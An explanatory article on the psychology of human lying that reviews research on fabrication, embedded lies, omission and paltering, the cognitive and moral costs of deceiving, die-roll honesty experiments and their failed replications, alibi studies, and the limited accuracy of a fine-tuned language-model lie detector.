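# Strategies Human Liars Use to Keep Deception Cheap

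## What a lie costs and how deceivers can lower the cost

Deception is the attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, whether or not the attempt works. People deceive with invented stories, but also with misleading true remarks, with silence and, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), with a wedding ring worn by someone unmarried. Much deception is small and routine. In work on negotiators, *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1996 finding by Bella DePaulo and colleagues that people tell one or two lies a day on average.

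Liars rarely make everything up, even in investigative interviews such as those police hold with suspects and witnesses. *A Scoping Review of the Literature on Embedded Truths and Lies* (Cacuci and Visu-Petra, 2026), which covers 43 studies bearing on such interviews, describes completely deceitful statements as extremely rare. A likely reason is that a false story takes work to build and keep up and can be disproved if someone checks it, whereas true material is already available.

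### Four forms of deception

A fabrication is an account, or part of one, that the speaker has made up. An embedded lie is a false detail in an otherwise truthful account, or a real experience that the speaker misrepresents, for example by giving it a false date. In an omission lie, the speaker deliberately leaves out information to keep it from the listener. Researchers call this a lie even when everything the speaker says is true.

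Paltering means making true statements to create a false impression, whereas an omission leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged. Rogers and colleagues illustrate paltering with Bill Clinton's January 1998 interview with Jim Lehrer, in which Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true, but Lehrer and many viewers inferred that there had never been one.

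Philosophers disagree about whether omissions and palters are lies. The definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as traditional excludes both, because it requires a liar to state something he or she believes to be false. But some philosophers count any deliberate withholding of information, or any statement meant to deceive, as a lie.

### Five kinds of cost

The mental effort of lying is the demand it places on attention and short-term memory while the person is speaking, which psychologists call cognitive load. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, list what a liar may have to do in an interview. He has to hold back the truth, invent a replacement, and keep it plausible and consistent with whatever the listener knows or may learn, while watching the listener for signs of doubt and his own behavior for anything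 that looks dishonest. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling*, adds decisions made before speaking, such as whether to deceive at all and which form of deceit the speaker finds morally acceptable. She also cautions that not every lie involves all of these tasks. Someone who answers "fine" when a spouse asks about the day is repeating a habitual phrase. Researchers still disagree about how often lying takes more effort than telling the truth.

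After a conversation ends, a liar who expects more questions has to remember what he made up. Truth tellers can rely on their memory of the event, although their accounts also drift, because people rebuild memories each time they recall them. According to Masip and colleagues, several earlier experiments found liars at least as consistent across interviews as truth tellers, apparently because the liars had rehearsed a story and stuck to it. A liar who knows that another interview is coming can therefore memorize his story in advance.

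Moral discomfort is the unpleasantness of seeing oneself as dishonest. Rogers and colleagues argue that people who deceive weigh how well the deceit will work against how much it will conflict with their view of themselves as moral. This discomfort can also add mental effort. *Limited capacity to lie* argues that a liar may have to manage guilty feelings and think up excuses while telling the story.

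Risk of exposure is the chance that the listener finds out. Demeanor contributes less to it than most people suppose, since observers who judge truthfulness from behavior do hardly better than chance. The risk comes more from what a listener can check or compare. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* that liars want to supply detail because people find detailed stories more believable, but that any detail a listener can check with a named witness or a camera could give the lie away.

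The penalty is what a liar suffers if exposed, such as a fine, a conviction or a ruined reputation. It is separate from the risk, which is the chance of exposure. If a liar has a 1 in 10 chance of exposure and would then pay a $500 fine, the expected loss is $50. A shorter story might cut the chance to 1 in 20 and the expected loss to $25, but the fine would still be $500.

Keeping a story simple can make lying easier in several ways. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues say liars like simple stories because a short account gives investigators fewer leads, leaves less to contradict in a later interview, and frees attention for watching the listener. Difficulty inventing details doesn't fully explain why liars say less. In one experiment they describe, everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about why they had done it. The interviewer never asked why, so the liars could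 have described the entire mission truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers.

### One afternoon, four answers

Suppose a man takes the bus into town on a Saturday. At three o'clock he shoplifts a bracelet from a jeweler's. He drinks a quick coffee at a café on the square and goes home. That evening a police officer asks him how he spent the afternoon.

He could fabricate: "I was at home all afternoon. My brother came round, we watched a film, and he left at five." That takes four invented facts (being at home, the visit, the film, and the time his brother left), and the officer can ask about each one. Why was his card used to buy a coffee in town? Does his brother remember the visit? Which film was it, and when did it finish? His brother would need to give the same answers.

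A man telling an embedded lie might say, "I took the bus into town, went round the museum for an hour, had a coffee and came home." He did all this, but on the previous Saturday, so only the date is false. He can describe the rooms and the ticket queue from memory, but he would be caught if someone asked to see his ticket.

If he chose omission, he would say: "I took the bus into town, had a coffee and came home." All of that happened.

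Or he could palter: "I went into town. Most Saturdays I sit in the café on the square all afternoon, and I was there today." Both sentences are true, and the officer will probably conclude that he spent this afternoon in the café too. But the officer could undo that impression by asking the natural question of how long he stayed today.

Whichever answer he picks, he would reveal that he was in the shop if he honestly answered either of two further questions, "Did you go anywhere else?" and "Were you in the jeweler's?" Every time he tells the story, he must remember to leave out the shop. The palterer must also remember what he has led the officer to think. The totals are as follows.

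| Answer | Facts he must invent | Facts he must remember beyond what really happened | Questions that would expose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Embedded lie | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Omission | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Palter | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers apply only to these sentences, and a fabricator who said more would do worse. The embedded lie is easier because the man draws on his own memory. The review *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes a model by Sporer and Schwandt in which liars either invent new material or adapt past experiences and "scripts", which are general knowledge of how such an event usually goes. Without past experiences or scripts, a liar's working memory is heavily loaded, which leaves less capacity for speaking.

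Omission looks easiest in every column, but the table counts questions without accounting for how likely they are. "Did you go anywhere else?" is a very ordinary follow-up question for an officer. As Rogers and colleagues point out, an omission succeeds only when the other person fails to ask or already holds the wrong belief. If the man answers "No, nowhere," his omission becomes an embedded lie. A palter gives the officer something to fill the missing hour, which may keep the officer from asking.

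The counts also leave out the effort of composing a statement. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, report that an outright lie is more mentally taxing than an omission, and Burgoon also places omissions among the easier forms of deception. Neither comparison establishes how difficult paltering is relative to the other forms. To palter, the man doesn't need any false facts, but he does need to come up with true sentences on the spot that mislead in the way he wants.

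Rogers and colleagues expected people to feel least moral discomfort about omission, more about paltering, and most about an outright false statement. The man who omits can tell himself that the officer never asked, and the man who palters can tell himself that he said nothing untrue. In the researchers' negotiation experiments, deceivers did find paltering easier to justify than false statements. The penalty for stealing the bracelet is the same for all four answers.

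### How researchers measure these costs

Much of the evidence comes from mock-suspect studies, in which some participants commit a staged offence or carry out a staged task, then lie or tell the truth about it in an interview. These studies are useful because the researchers know who is lying, which is often uncertain in real investigations.

Masip and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 criminology students. The 24 "guilty" students used a key they were given to enter a seminar room and steal a wallet. An experimenter then told them they were under suspicion and had to convince an interviewer that they had spent the time doing four short tasks in an office, including playing Tetris and looking up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia. Before the interview, they could ask the experimenter any questions about the tasks. The 24 "innocent" students had actually done the tasks. Interviewers who did not know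 which students were guilty asked 16 specific questions about the alibi and pressed for quick answers. A week later, without warning, different interviewers asked the same questions again. Any student an interviewer judged to be lying had to write a page about their least favorite high school course.

The memory burden showed in the surprise second interview, where the innocent students gave the same answer both times to 89 percent of the questions and the guilty students to 71 percent. The study was small, and the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random. They drew the thieves from the morning classes and the innocent students from the evening ones, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

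Researchers usually report such a gap as an effect size, so that they can compare results from studies with different scales. The commonest is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. After the interviews Masip and colleagues asked the students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much mental effort they had put in and how difficult the interview had been. For the first interview the guilty students averaged 2.99 and the innocent ones 1.97. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores scatter around their group's average, were 0.96 and 0.86. The calculation runs:

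*d* = (2.99 − 1.97) / √[(0.96² + 0.86²) / 2] = 1.02 / 0.91 ≈ 1.12

A *d* of 1.12 is a large effect, since by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would report more strain than a randomly chosen truth teller about 79% of the time. Some papers report *g* instead, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples.

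Vrij, Granhag and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a method that pools the effect sizes from many studies and normally gives more weight to the more precise ones. This one combined 39 studies in which trained coders scored adults' statements on a checklist of 19 features thought to mark truthful accounts. Truth tellers scored higher, with a *d* of 0.55. The average difference is dependable, but the score is a poor guide to any one person, since a truth teller would outscore a liar only about 65 times in 100. Pooling also cannot correct weaknesses that the studies share, such as the focus on total fabrications that Vrij, Fisher and Leal note in most research on lying.

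Experimenters often decide what form the lie will take. Masip's thieves had to claim they had been doing four short tasks in an office they had never entered. Given the choice, some would surely have described an hour they had actually lived through, as the man in the example did with his museum visit. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019) did study accounts that mixed truth and lies, but the researchers dictated which of two errands each participant had to lie about. Among the studies that Cacuci and Visu-Petra reviewed, there were 11 in which researchers told participants to mix truth with lies and 32 in which participants reported doing so unprompted. An experiment that dictates the lie can measure how much effort it takes, but can't show which lie the person would have chosen to reduce that effort.

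Ordering participants to lie also changes the costs of lying. *Deceptively simple* lists common criticisms of laboratory lies, including that the experimenter requests and approves them, the stakes are low, and participants have little motivation. Approval presumably removes most of the moral discomfort, and a page about a disliked school course is a light penalty compared with a criminal record. But Burgoon observes that if participants choose whether to lie, and only confident, honest-looking people do, the researcher can't separate the effect of lying from the effect of being good at it.

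Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, tested how much it matters whether people are told to cheat. They gave 433 students an online trivia quiz with a bonus for ten correct answers, and made two of the questions so obscure that almost nobody could answer them without looking them up. They told some students to cheat and merely left the others able to. Of the 237 in the second group whose conduct was clear, 175 cheated. In a later reaction-time test, the students had to deny recognizing the answers to the obscure questions. Instructed and voluntary cheaters looked alike on this measure, as both were slower to press "no" for those answers than for irrelevant ones. But the researchers instructed everybody to make the denials, so even the voluntary cheaters had chosen only to cheat, not to lie about it. The test also had only two keys, so students could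 not leave something out or mislead with the truth.

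## Whether lying takes more effort than telling the truth

The guilty students in Masip's experiment rated their interview as far more effortful than the innocent students did. But *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) reported experiments in which people lied more when they had to answer in a hurry, whereas they should lean toward the truth if lying generally takes more effort. Psychologists have argued over that result ever since.

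### A die under a cup

In the first experiment, 76 first-year students each sat in a cubicle with a die under a paper cup. They shook the cup, looked at the die through a small hole in the top, and then rolled at least twice more, but only the first roll counted. The researchers would pick some students at random and pay them 10 Israeli shekels (about $2.50) for each point they reported, so a student who claimed a 6 could earn about $15. One group had 20 seconds to roll and type in the number, and the other had no time limit. The researchers left out four students who missed the deadline.

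Only the students could see their dice, so the researchers could not tell which students lied. They could only compare each group's average report with 3.5, the expected average for a fair die. Students with no time limit reported 3.87 on average, and hurried students reported 4.56.

Three rolls give a liar a convenient number to borrow. Shalvi and others had found earlier that when people rolled three times, the numbers they reported for the first roll looked like the highest of the three. A student who does this tells an embedded lie, because the number really came up and only its place in the sequence is false. If everybody did it, the average would be 4.96. The hurried students' average is what would result if about 73 percent of them did it and the others were honest:

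(4.56 − 3.50) / (4.96 − 3.50) ≈ 0.73

The same calculation gives about 25 percent for the unhurried students. Both figures are rough because each group had only about 36 students.

Shalvi and colleagues think that reporting a later roll feels more legitimate than inventing a number, and so makes lying less morally uncomfortable. In the second experiment they removed that excuse by having another 74 students roll only once, so a liar had to claim a number that had not come up. Two students answered too late and were left out. The students given eight seconds to answer reported an average of 4.38, while the unhurried students reported an average of 3.42, which is about what honest people would report. The hurried students had probably not misread or forgotten their rolls. When the researchers gave 26 other students the same time limits and then lifted the cups to check, 25 had remembered the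 right number.

Shalvi and colleagues explain these results with a common distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people's quick response is the self-serving one, and that with more time people consider whether they could justify a lie. Those who saw a higher number on a later roll have an excuse, and some of them still lie, while those without an excuse tell the truth. Among the hurried students who rolled only once, those who reported higher numbers felt worse afterward, which fits this account.

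In this account, honesty takes more effort than lying. But a liar has almost nothing to do in the task. He changes one digit, nobody questions him, and nobody can catch or punish him. Even if the result is right, it shows how hard it is to resist a profitable lie, not whether making up a story is easy.

### What happened when others repeated it

The first objection came within a year, when Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) argued in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* that students in the original experiment could have settled on a lie before they felt any time pressure, because the clock started only after they had read how the payment worked. In Foerster's own version, which used an eight-sided die and collected many reports from each person, the quick answer was sometimes the honest one. Shalvi's group replied in *Honesty requires time* (2013) that the many changes made the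 two studies hard to compare. They also pointed out that Foerster's participants had lied at the beginning of the session but not at the end, which they counted as support for their own view.

Other evidence goes against the idea that people need spare mental capacity to be honest, which implies that they should lie more under a heavy mental load. In the main experiment of *Limited capacity to lie*, 173 people rolled a die three times under either a heavy or a light mental load and were paid for one of the rolls. Those with the light load reported suspiciously high numbers for the paid roll, while those with the heavy load reported numbers that looked honest.

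The most direct test came from Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*. They repeated the one-roll experiment twice and registered their plans before collecting data. They first tested 428 participants in large sessions. Because the original study had not used large sessions, they then tested 297 people in small groups. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either attempt.

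In the original one-roll experiment, the gap between the hurried and unhurried students was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.57. The replications found correlations between time pressure and cheating of 0.05 and 0.03, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10 and 0.06. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In the first replication, the data were 16 times as probable if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. In the second, they were almost 10 times as probable. The same analysis of the original data found only weak evidence of an effect.

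In the University of Amsterdam's announcement, *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020), Bruno Verschuere, one of the replicators, blamed the earlier studies' small samples for the difference in results. The announcement also presents the result as a sign that people prefer honesty even under pressure, but that doesn't follow from the comparison. If hurried and unhurried people cheat equally often, the experiment gives no reason to call either honesty or lying the automatic response.

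Both replications copied the one-roll version. FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists this paper as the only replication and marks the outcome as failed. That record therefore has no direct replication of the three-roll version, in which people could lie by reporting a number they had actually rolled on another throw, although a later study adapted that version.

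### Two theories of how people produce lies

The dispute rests on two accounts of what happens just before someone lies. In the older one, the truth comes to mind first and the liar has to hold it back. Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal included mental effort in their four-factor theory of 1981, along with arousal, emotion and attempts to control one's own behavior. Walczyk and colleagues divided the mental work of lying into stages in their Activation-Decision-Construction-Action theory of 2014. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues call it the most elaborate theory of its kind.

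When the officer asks how he spent the afternoon, the man who stole the bracelet remembers the jeweler's shop (activation). He decides whether to deceive and how (decision), makes up another answer (construction), and gives it (action). Any of these stages can add mental effort. Walczyk's group expects lying to be harder when the truth is more firmly fixed in memory and easier when the liar has rehearsed more.

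There is good evidence that lying activates the truth, at least in yes-or-no tests. *Lying relies on the truth* (Debey et al., 2014) describes an experiment by Duran's group in which people answered questions about themselves by moving a Nintendo Wii remote toward "yes" or "no" on a screen. When they lied, their arms drifted toward the true answer on the way to the false one. Debey's group then showed people the word "yes" or "no" next to each question as a distraction. Seeing the true answer made people respond faster even when their task was to lie, as expected if they had to find the truth before they could reverse it.

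McCornack and colleagues dispute this view in Information Manipulation Theory 2, also from 2014. They hold that people build what they say piece by piece from whatever is easiest to retrieve, and that the truth has no special priority. If a false or partial answer is the easiest to retrieve, telling the truth can take more effort than lying.

Applied to the man's answers, the theories lead to different expectations about mental effort.

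| Answer | If the truth comes first and he must hold it back | If he uses whatever is easiest to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (at home with his brother) | The hardest answer, since he has to suppress the real afternoon and construct another | Hard if he has no story ready, easy if he has told this one before |
| Embedded lie (last Saturday's museum visit) | Easier than a fabrication, but harder than the truth, because today's events still come to mind | As easy as the truth, or easier if the museum comes to mind more readily than today |
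| Omission (the bus and the coffee, without the shop) | A small extra effort to keep the shop from slipping out | No extra effort unless the shop is uppermost in his mind |

In *Deception and Cognitive Load*, Sporer (2016) takes a middle position on omission. He accepts that people may adjust their words as they go in everyday lies, but argues that cutting something out of rapid speech still uses working memory and can cause slips and delays.

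Sporer adds that building a fabrication from scripts saves effort but makes the story more typical and less detailed. In one comparison, raters judged invented accounts of important life events more abstract than real ones (*d* = 0.48). He expects the difference to shrink for older events, because people telling the truth about the distant past also fill gaps with general knowledge.

### Measuring the effort in milliseconds

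The Sheffield lie test is a common way to time yes-or-no lies. *When deception becomes easy* explains that short questions such as "Did you buy a newspaper today?" appear on a screen, and a cue such as the text color signals whether to answer truthfully or lie. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies that used this and similar computer tests, with 3,307 participants. Lies took longer than truths, with a *d* of 1.05 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. The effect varied widely between studies and was smaller, though still large, when participants were told to avoid detection.

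In interviews, by contrast, two older meta-analyses found almost no difference in how quickly liars and truth tellers responded (*d* = 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues blame crude measurement, since the researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and did not press people to answer fast. They may be right, but police interviews have much the same features, so these smaller figures are probably a better guide to what an officer could notice.

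Even in the laboratory, how much lying slows people's answers depends on circumstances. Verschuere's group had some people lie on 75 percent of trials and others on 25 percent, and lying slowed the frequent liars less. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that people answered faster when a question required them to lie, while a control group with nothing to lie about answered every question at the same speed. Mapala and colleagues cautioned against generalizing from earlier studies.

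If lying uses up mental capacity, a second task that also uses capacity should slow lies more than truths. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* by pooling 21 response-time studies with 792 participants, including 11 unpublished studies. Truth tellers were consistently faster, but there was no evidence that a second task widened the gap. Perhaps the second task slows true answers about as much as false ones. Interviewers who add mental load ask for longer accounts, so this result does not settle whether their methods work.

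### Intuition and cheating for money

Köbis and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2019 on the question the die experiment had raised. The team included Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, who had run that experiment, and Verschuere, who took part in the replications. They combined experiments in which people could gain by lying while the researchers pushed them to rely on intuition, for instance by hurrying or tiring them. According to *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the meta-analysis found that relying on intuition led more people to cheat when the victim was abstract, such as the experimenters' budget, but made no significant difference when a specific person would lose out. Köbis's group suggested that an impulse to avoid hurting people might cancel out the selfish impulse.

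Cheng and colleagues doubted the evidence behind this explanation. Many of the experiments relied on tiring people's self-control or on subtle verbal cues, and in later tests these methods have often had almost no effect on behavior. Studies with positive results also seemed to have been easier to publish. So they ran their own preregistered experiment with 764 participants in China.

The participants rolled three dice on their phones and reported the first roll for one yuan per point. Half had a 13-second time limit. Half believed they were splitting a seven-yuan pot with another player, who did not exist. Because the app recorded every roll, the researchers could identify each cheat, which Shalvi's group could not do.

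Time pressure again made no significant difference, with 27 percent of the hurried participants and 25 percent of the others cheating. Having a specific victim did matter, but the effect was the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had expected. About 30 percent cheated when another player would lose money, compared with 22 percent when nobody specific would. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have made the task feel like a game that people were trying to win.

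The experiment has weaknesses. Hurried participants reported only slightly more pressure than the others (2.65 versus 2.39 on a five-point scale). Some participants may also have suspected that the app was recording their rolls, which would bring back the risk of exposure that the paper cup had removed. And about a third of recruits dropped out or gave unusable data. Still, three large preregistered tests have now failed to find that hurrying people makes them cheat more, and the original finding came from two groups of 72.

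### Why the results seem to conflict

Response-time studies find that lying is slower than telling the truth, while die-roll experiments do not show that time pressure makes people more or less honest. These findings need not conflict, because the two kinds of study measure different things. In the Sheffield test, the experimenter decides when participants lie, and they must work out the true answer to know which key is wrong. This design almost guarantees that they think of the truth before they lie. In a die-roll experiment, participants decide for themselves whether to lie, and the lie is a single digit. Their choice depends on how tempted they feel and how easily they can excuse the lie, so moral discomfort matters more than the effort of composing an answer.

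A liar telling a story can prepare, pause naturally and choose what to talk about, and can work hard at the story without starting to speak any later. Sporer re-examined an experiment on telling events in reverse order. Among participants who had told their stories in the ordinary order, he found little support for the idea that liars were under greater mental strain. For example, the liars mentioned more sounds and voices than the truth tellers did. However, *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reports that liars were much slower to respond, and suggests that this may be partly because they had little time to prepare.

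### A ready-made alibi

Preparation can do more than shorten the delay. Fradera (2018), in *Cognitive approach to lie detection rendered useless by made-up alibi*, describes experiments that Anna Foerster's team at the University of Würzburg published in 2017. Each participant went alone into a room and opened an envelope with instructions to draw shapes on a sheet of paper, tear it up and hide the pieces. The instructions then supplied a false alibi. If anyone asked, the participant was to say they had used a USB stick to email a file.

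In another room, participants answered yes-or-no questions on a computer. Some questions were about the mission and others were routine, such as whether they had crossed a street that day. One text color meant they should answer routine questions truthfully and mission questions according to the alibi. Another color meant the opposite, so they lied about their day and told the truth about the mission.

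On the routine questions, people were slower and less accurate when they lied, as usual. On the mission questions, they were slower and less accurate when they told the truth, and this reversed gap was almost as large as the usual one. In a second experiment, participants answered by sliding a finger across an iPad. When they lied about their day, their fingers curved toward the true answer. On mission questions, their fingers moved more slowly and curved more when they told the truth.

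To check that the mission questions themselves were not responsible, Foerster's team ran a version in which participants carried out the same mission and heard about the same alternative actions but had no alibi to defend. Participants again told the truth faster than they lied. Suchotzki and other colleagues tested false alibis separately in 2018 and found that an alibi removed the difference between lies and truths but did not make lies faster than truths.

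The design leaves some doubt about what the reversal means. Participants were slower whenever the color called for the opposite answer, whether that answer was a lie about crossing the street or the truth about the torn paper. They may have treated the alibi as their normal answer, so that the delay came from switching answers and not from difficulty in being truthful. That would still undermine lie detection by response time, because guilty people with an alibi could look like innocent people telling the truth. The first experiment also excluded 8 of its 44 recruits for making too many errors, and many of the people excluded across the experiments had apparently not followed the alibi instructions, so the results describe only people who managed to adopt the false story.

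Using an alibi moves part of the mental effort of lying to before the interview, because someone has to invent the alibi and the liar has to learn it. The liar still has to remember it and could still be caught.

### Which lies take extra effort

Lying most clearly takes more effort than telling the truth when someone quickly denies, without rehearsal, something they know well. If an officer suddenly asks a thief, "Were you in the jeweler's?", a false "no" will probably take slightly longer than a true one. If the thief has rehearsed his answer, the delay may shrink or disappear.

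Inventing a story on the spot probably also takes more effort than telling the truth. Liars often say it does, and liars with little time to prepare tend to take longer to start speaking. But in ordinary interviews the delay is close to zero on average, so a listener can't rely on it to detect the effort. A prepared false story can be easy to tell but hard to remember, as it was for Masip's guilty students in their surprise second interview.

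Someone who lies about a single number for money has almost nothing to make up. Large tests have shown neither that people lie more when hurried nor that honesty is automatic.

Researchers have the least evidence about embedded lies and omissions in ordinary speech. Under both theories, these could be easier than a complete fabrication, and studies have found that omission takes less effort than an outright lie. But neither the response-time tests nor the die task lets a person describe a real afternoon and give it a false date, as the man with the museum visit did.

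## Lies built from real experiences

Reaction-time tests and die rolls give people little control over the content of their lies. In *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*, Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013) left the content open in two small studies, with 35 and 22 participants. Participants first told a true story about a memorable event, then lied about the same event and afterward explained how they had chosen what to say. In the first study, 67 percent of the liars replaced the event with something else that had really happened to them, as did 86 percent in the second.

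Samples this small give only rough rates. Given sampling error, the first result is consistent with a true rate of about 50 to 80 percent, and the second with about 67 to 95 percent. Even at 50 percent, borrowing a real event would be as common as all other methods combined. Most of the separate details also came from the liars' own lives, and tended to be typical or routine things they had done often and recently.

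*The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements* (Verigin, 2019) cites an experiment in which 44 mock criminals had to give deceptive statements. More than half of them said that over a fifth of their statement was true. People who consider themselves good liars also favor mixing lies with truth, according to the survey in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*. *Cues to deception* (Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of the day and lied about another.

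### What a real memory supplies

Verigin gives the example of an arsonist who set a fire yesterday and claims he was at the gym. The arsonist describes an earlier visit exactly as it happened and lies only about the day and time. He doesn't have to make up what the room looked like, which exercises he did first or how tired he felt, because he remembers all of it. If the police interview him again next week, he can go back to the same memory and only has to keep track of the false day and time.

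The arsonist therefore needs less mental effort and has less to remember. This is an inference from how memory works, since Leins and colleagues studied what people chose to say and did not measure either effect.

A borrowed memory can also expose a liar. Suppose the bracelet thief really went to the museum on an earlier Saturday, when it was raining and a school party filled the main hall. If he mentions either, an officer who calls the museum may learn that the Saturday he is lying about was dry and quiet. He therefore has to remove anything specific to the earlier day before he speaks. This may be why the liars in the two studies preferred frequent and routine events. A visit much like fifty others has little that ties it to a particular date. But repeated visits tend to blur together, so he may have few details to offer if the officer presses him.

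A liar who gives a false date for a real museum visit is less likely to be exposed by unexpected questions, since he could draw the museum's floor plan, but he would still be caught if asked for his ticket. He may also feel less moral discomfort, since he changes only when a real event happened, like the students who reported a later die roll as their first. Nobody has tested whether spoken alibis reduce discomfort in this way.

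A memory with a false date also makes a common way of judging accounts less reliable. In their 1981 theory of Reality Monitoring, Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places, times and feelings than memories of imagined ones. Lie-detection researchers turned the theory into a checklist of features to look for in a statement. The arsonist's account should score well on it, because he really was at the gym. Leins and colleagues therefore warn that methods based on content may fail when liars report past experiences. An experiment by Gnisci, Caso and Vrij (2010), which Verigin describes, partly supports this warning. The checklist worked best against liars who invented their stories and less well against liars who drew on past experiences, but it could still tell the second group from truth tellers.

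An embedded lie can also change only part of a true account. In Verigin's other example, a burglar reports most of his day truthfully and lies only about the hours of the burglary. He has to account for those hours, and memory helps him only if he describes a real experience.

### How much of an altered story is false

*When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) examines how much of a deceptive story is false when it is built from a real experience. In the study, 1,042 people wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, rewrote it to make it deceptive, marked the words that were lies, and said where each lie had come from.

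One pair of accounts in the paper describes a car accident. An invented pair on the same subject shows how the method works. The true version might read: "I was driving my sister home in the rain when a van ran into us at a junction. The door wouldn't open, but neither of us was hurt, and a neighbor gave us a ride home." The altered version might read: "I was driving my sister home in the rain when a van ran into us at a junction. The door wouldn't open, I broke my wrist and spent the night in the hospital." Eleven of the 33 words in the altered version are false, and even those could be based on a real experience if the writer had once broken a wrist skiing.

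On average the participants marked 32 percent of their words as lies, so the other two-thirds were true. Of the lies themselves, 36 percent drew directly on the writer's own past and another 10 percent drew on it more loosely, while 34 percent came from imagination. If all the lies were about equally long, a 100-word deceptive account would contain only about 11 words that the writer had simply imagined:

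100 × 0.32 × 0.34 ≈ 11

The journal version, *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (2025), describes the lies as largely derived from personal experience. This somewhat overstates the result, since 36 and 10 percent add up to only 46 percent, and imagination was nearly as common a source as direct experience. Still, little in these accounts was invented from nothing.

These percentages don't measure how often liars choose this method, because Loconte and Kleinberg told everyone to alter a real event. That instruction also helps explain why so much of each story was true, since people who already have a complete true account have good reason to keep most of it. The people in Leins's studies had no such instruction and often described a different event instead, so their stories may have been almost entirely true except for when the events happened.

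### What a detector makes of mostly true accounts

Loconte and Kleinberg then tested whether software could tell the altered accounts from the true ones. Their best result came from a version of Llama 3, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, which they trained further for the task. It classified 64 percent of the accounts correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It correctly identified 73 percent of the deceptive accounts but only 55 percent of the truthful ones.

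An older detector did worse. Its accuracy fell from 79 percent on earlier material to 56 percent on these accounts, and it caught only 35 percent of the deceptive ones. If the test contained equal numbers of true and altered accounts, it must have accepted about 77 percent of the true ones. It labeled most accounts of both kinds true, perhaps because two-thirds of each lie was true.

Most people who give statements are probably honest, so an investigator would get much worse results than these figures suggest. Take 100 statements, of which 10 are deceptive. The better model would catch about 7 of the 10, since 10 × 0.73 = 7.3. But it would also wrongly flag 45 percent of the 90 truthful statements, which is about 41. The share of flags that are right is then:

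7.3 / (7.3 + 40.5) ≈ 0.15

So about 85 percent of the people the model flagged would have told the truth. A flag would raise the chance that a statement is deceptive from 10 percent to 15 percent, and no flag would lower it to about 5 percent. Someone who believed all 100 people would be right 90 times, while the model would be right about 57 times. The older detector would raise fewer false alarms, about 21, but it would catch only 3 or 4 of the liars, so about the same share of its flags would be right.

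If half of the statements were deceptive, about 62 percent of the better model's flags would be right. Only the number of liars differs between the two cases. A detector with this accuracy could perhaps help someone decide which of many statements to check first, but it is too unreliable for deciding whom to accuse.

Larger and newer models might do better than Llama 3, which is modest by current standards, but it is hard to guess how much better. *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* reports minimal differences in language between the lies and the true passages. Human review may not improve the weaker results either. Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, a dissertation covering five studies, found that people who worked with a machine's predictions either made its results worse or made no difference.

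Altering a real event therefore lowers the risk that software will detect the lie from its wording, but not the risk that somebody checks the facts. In the car accident example, the hospital would have no record of the night the writer claimed to have spent there.

### Whether true surroundings make a lie more detailed

Truthful accounts usually contain more detail than deceptive ones, so a short answer in the middle of a detailed account might draw attention. Liars who mix truth and lies therefore have a reason to make the parts equally detailed, either by adding detail to the false part or by leaving some out of the true part.

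Verigin tested this with 144 German-speaking students in an experiment also published as *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*. One errand was to walk across campus and take photographs for a café flyer. The other was to wait at a bus stop for a woman named Michelle, who did not exist, and write down the buses that came and went. Some students did both errands, some did one and some did neither, but all then had to convince an interviewer that they had done both. Coders counted each mention of something seen, heard or felt, and of a place or a time.

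The published averages allow a reader to work out the score for each part of each kind of statement.

| What the student said | Details about the first errand | Details about the second errand |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts true | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| True, then false | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| False, then true | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Both parts false | 25.4 | 21.6 |

Lies were clearly more detailed when told alongside a truth than alongside another lie. Students who lied first and then told the truth gave almost as many details in the lie (33.0) as in the truth (34.3). The truths were only slightly less detailed when paired with a lie, so the students seem to have matched the two parts mainly by adding detail to the lie.

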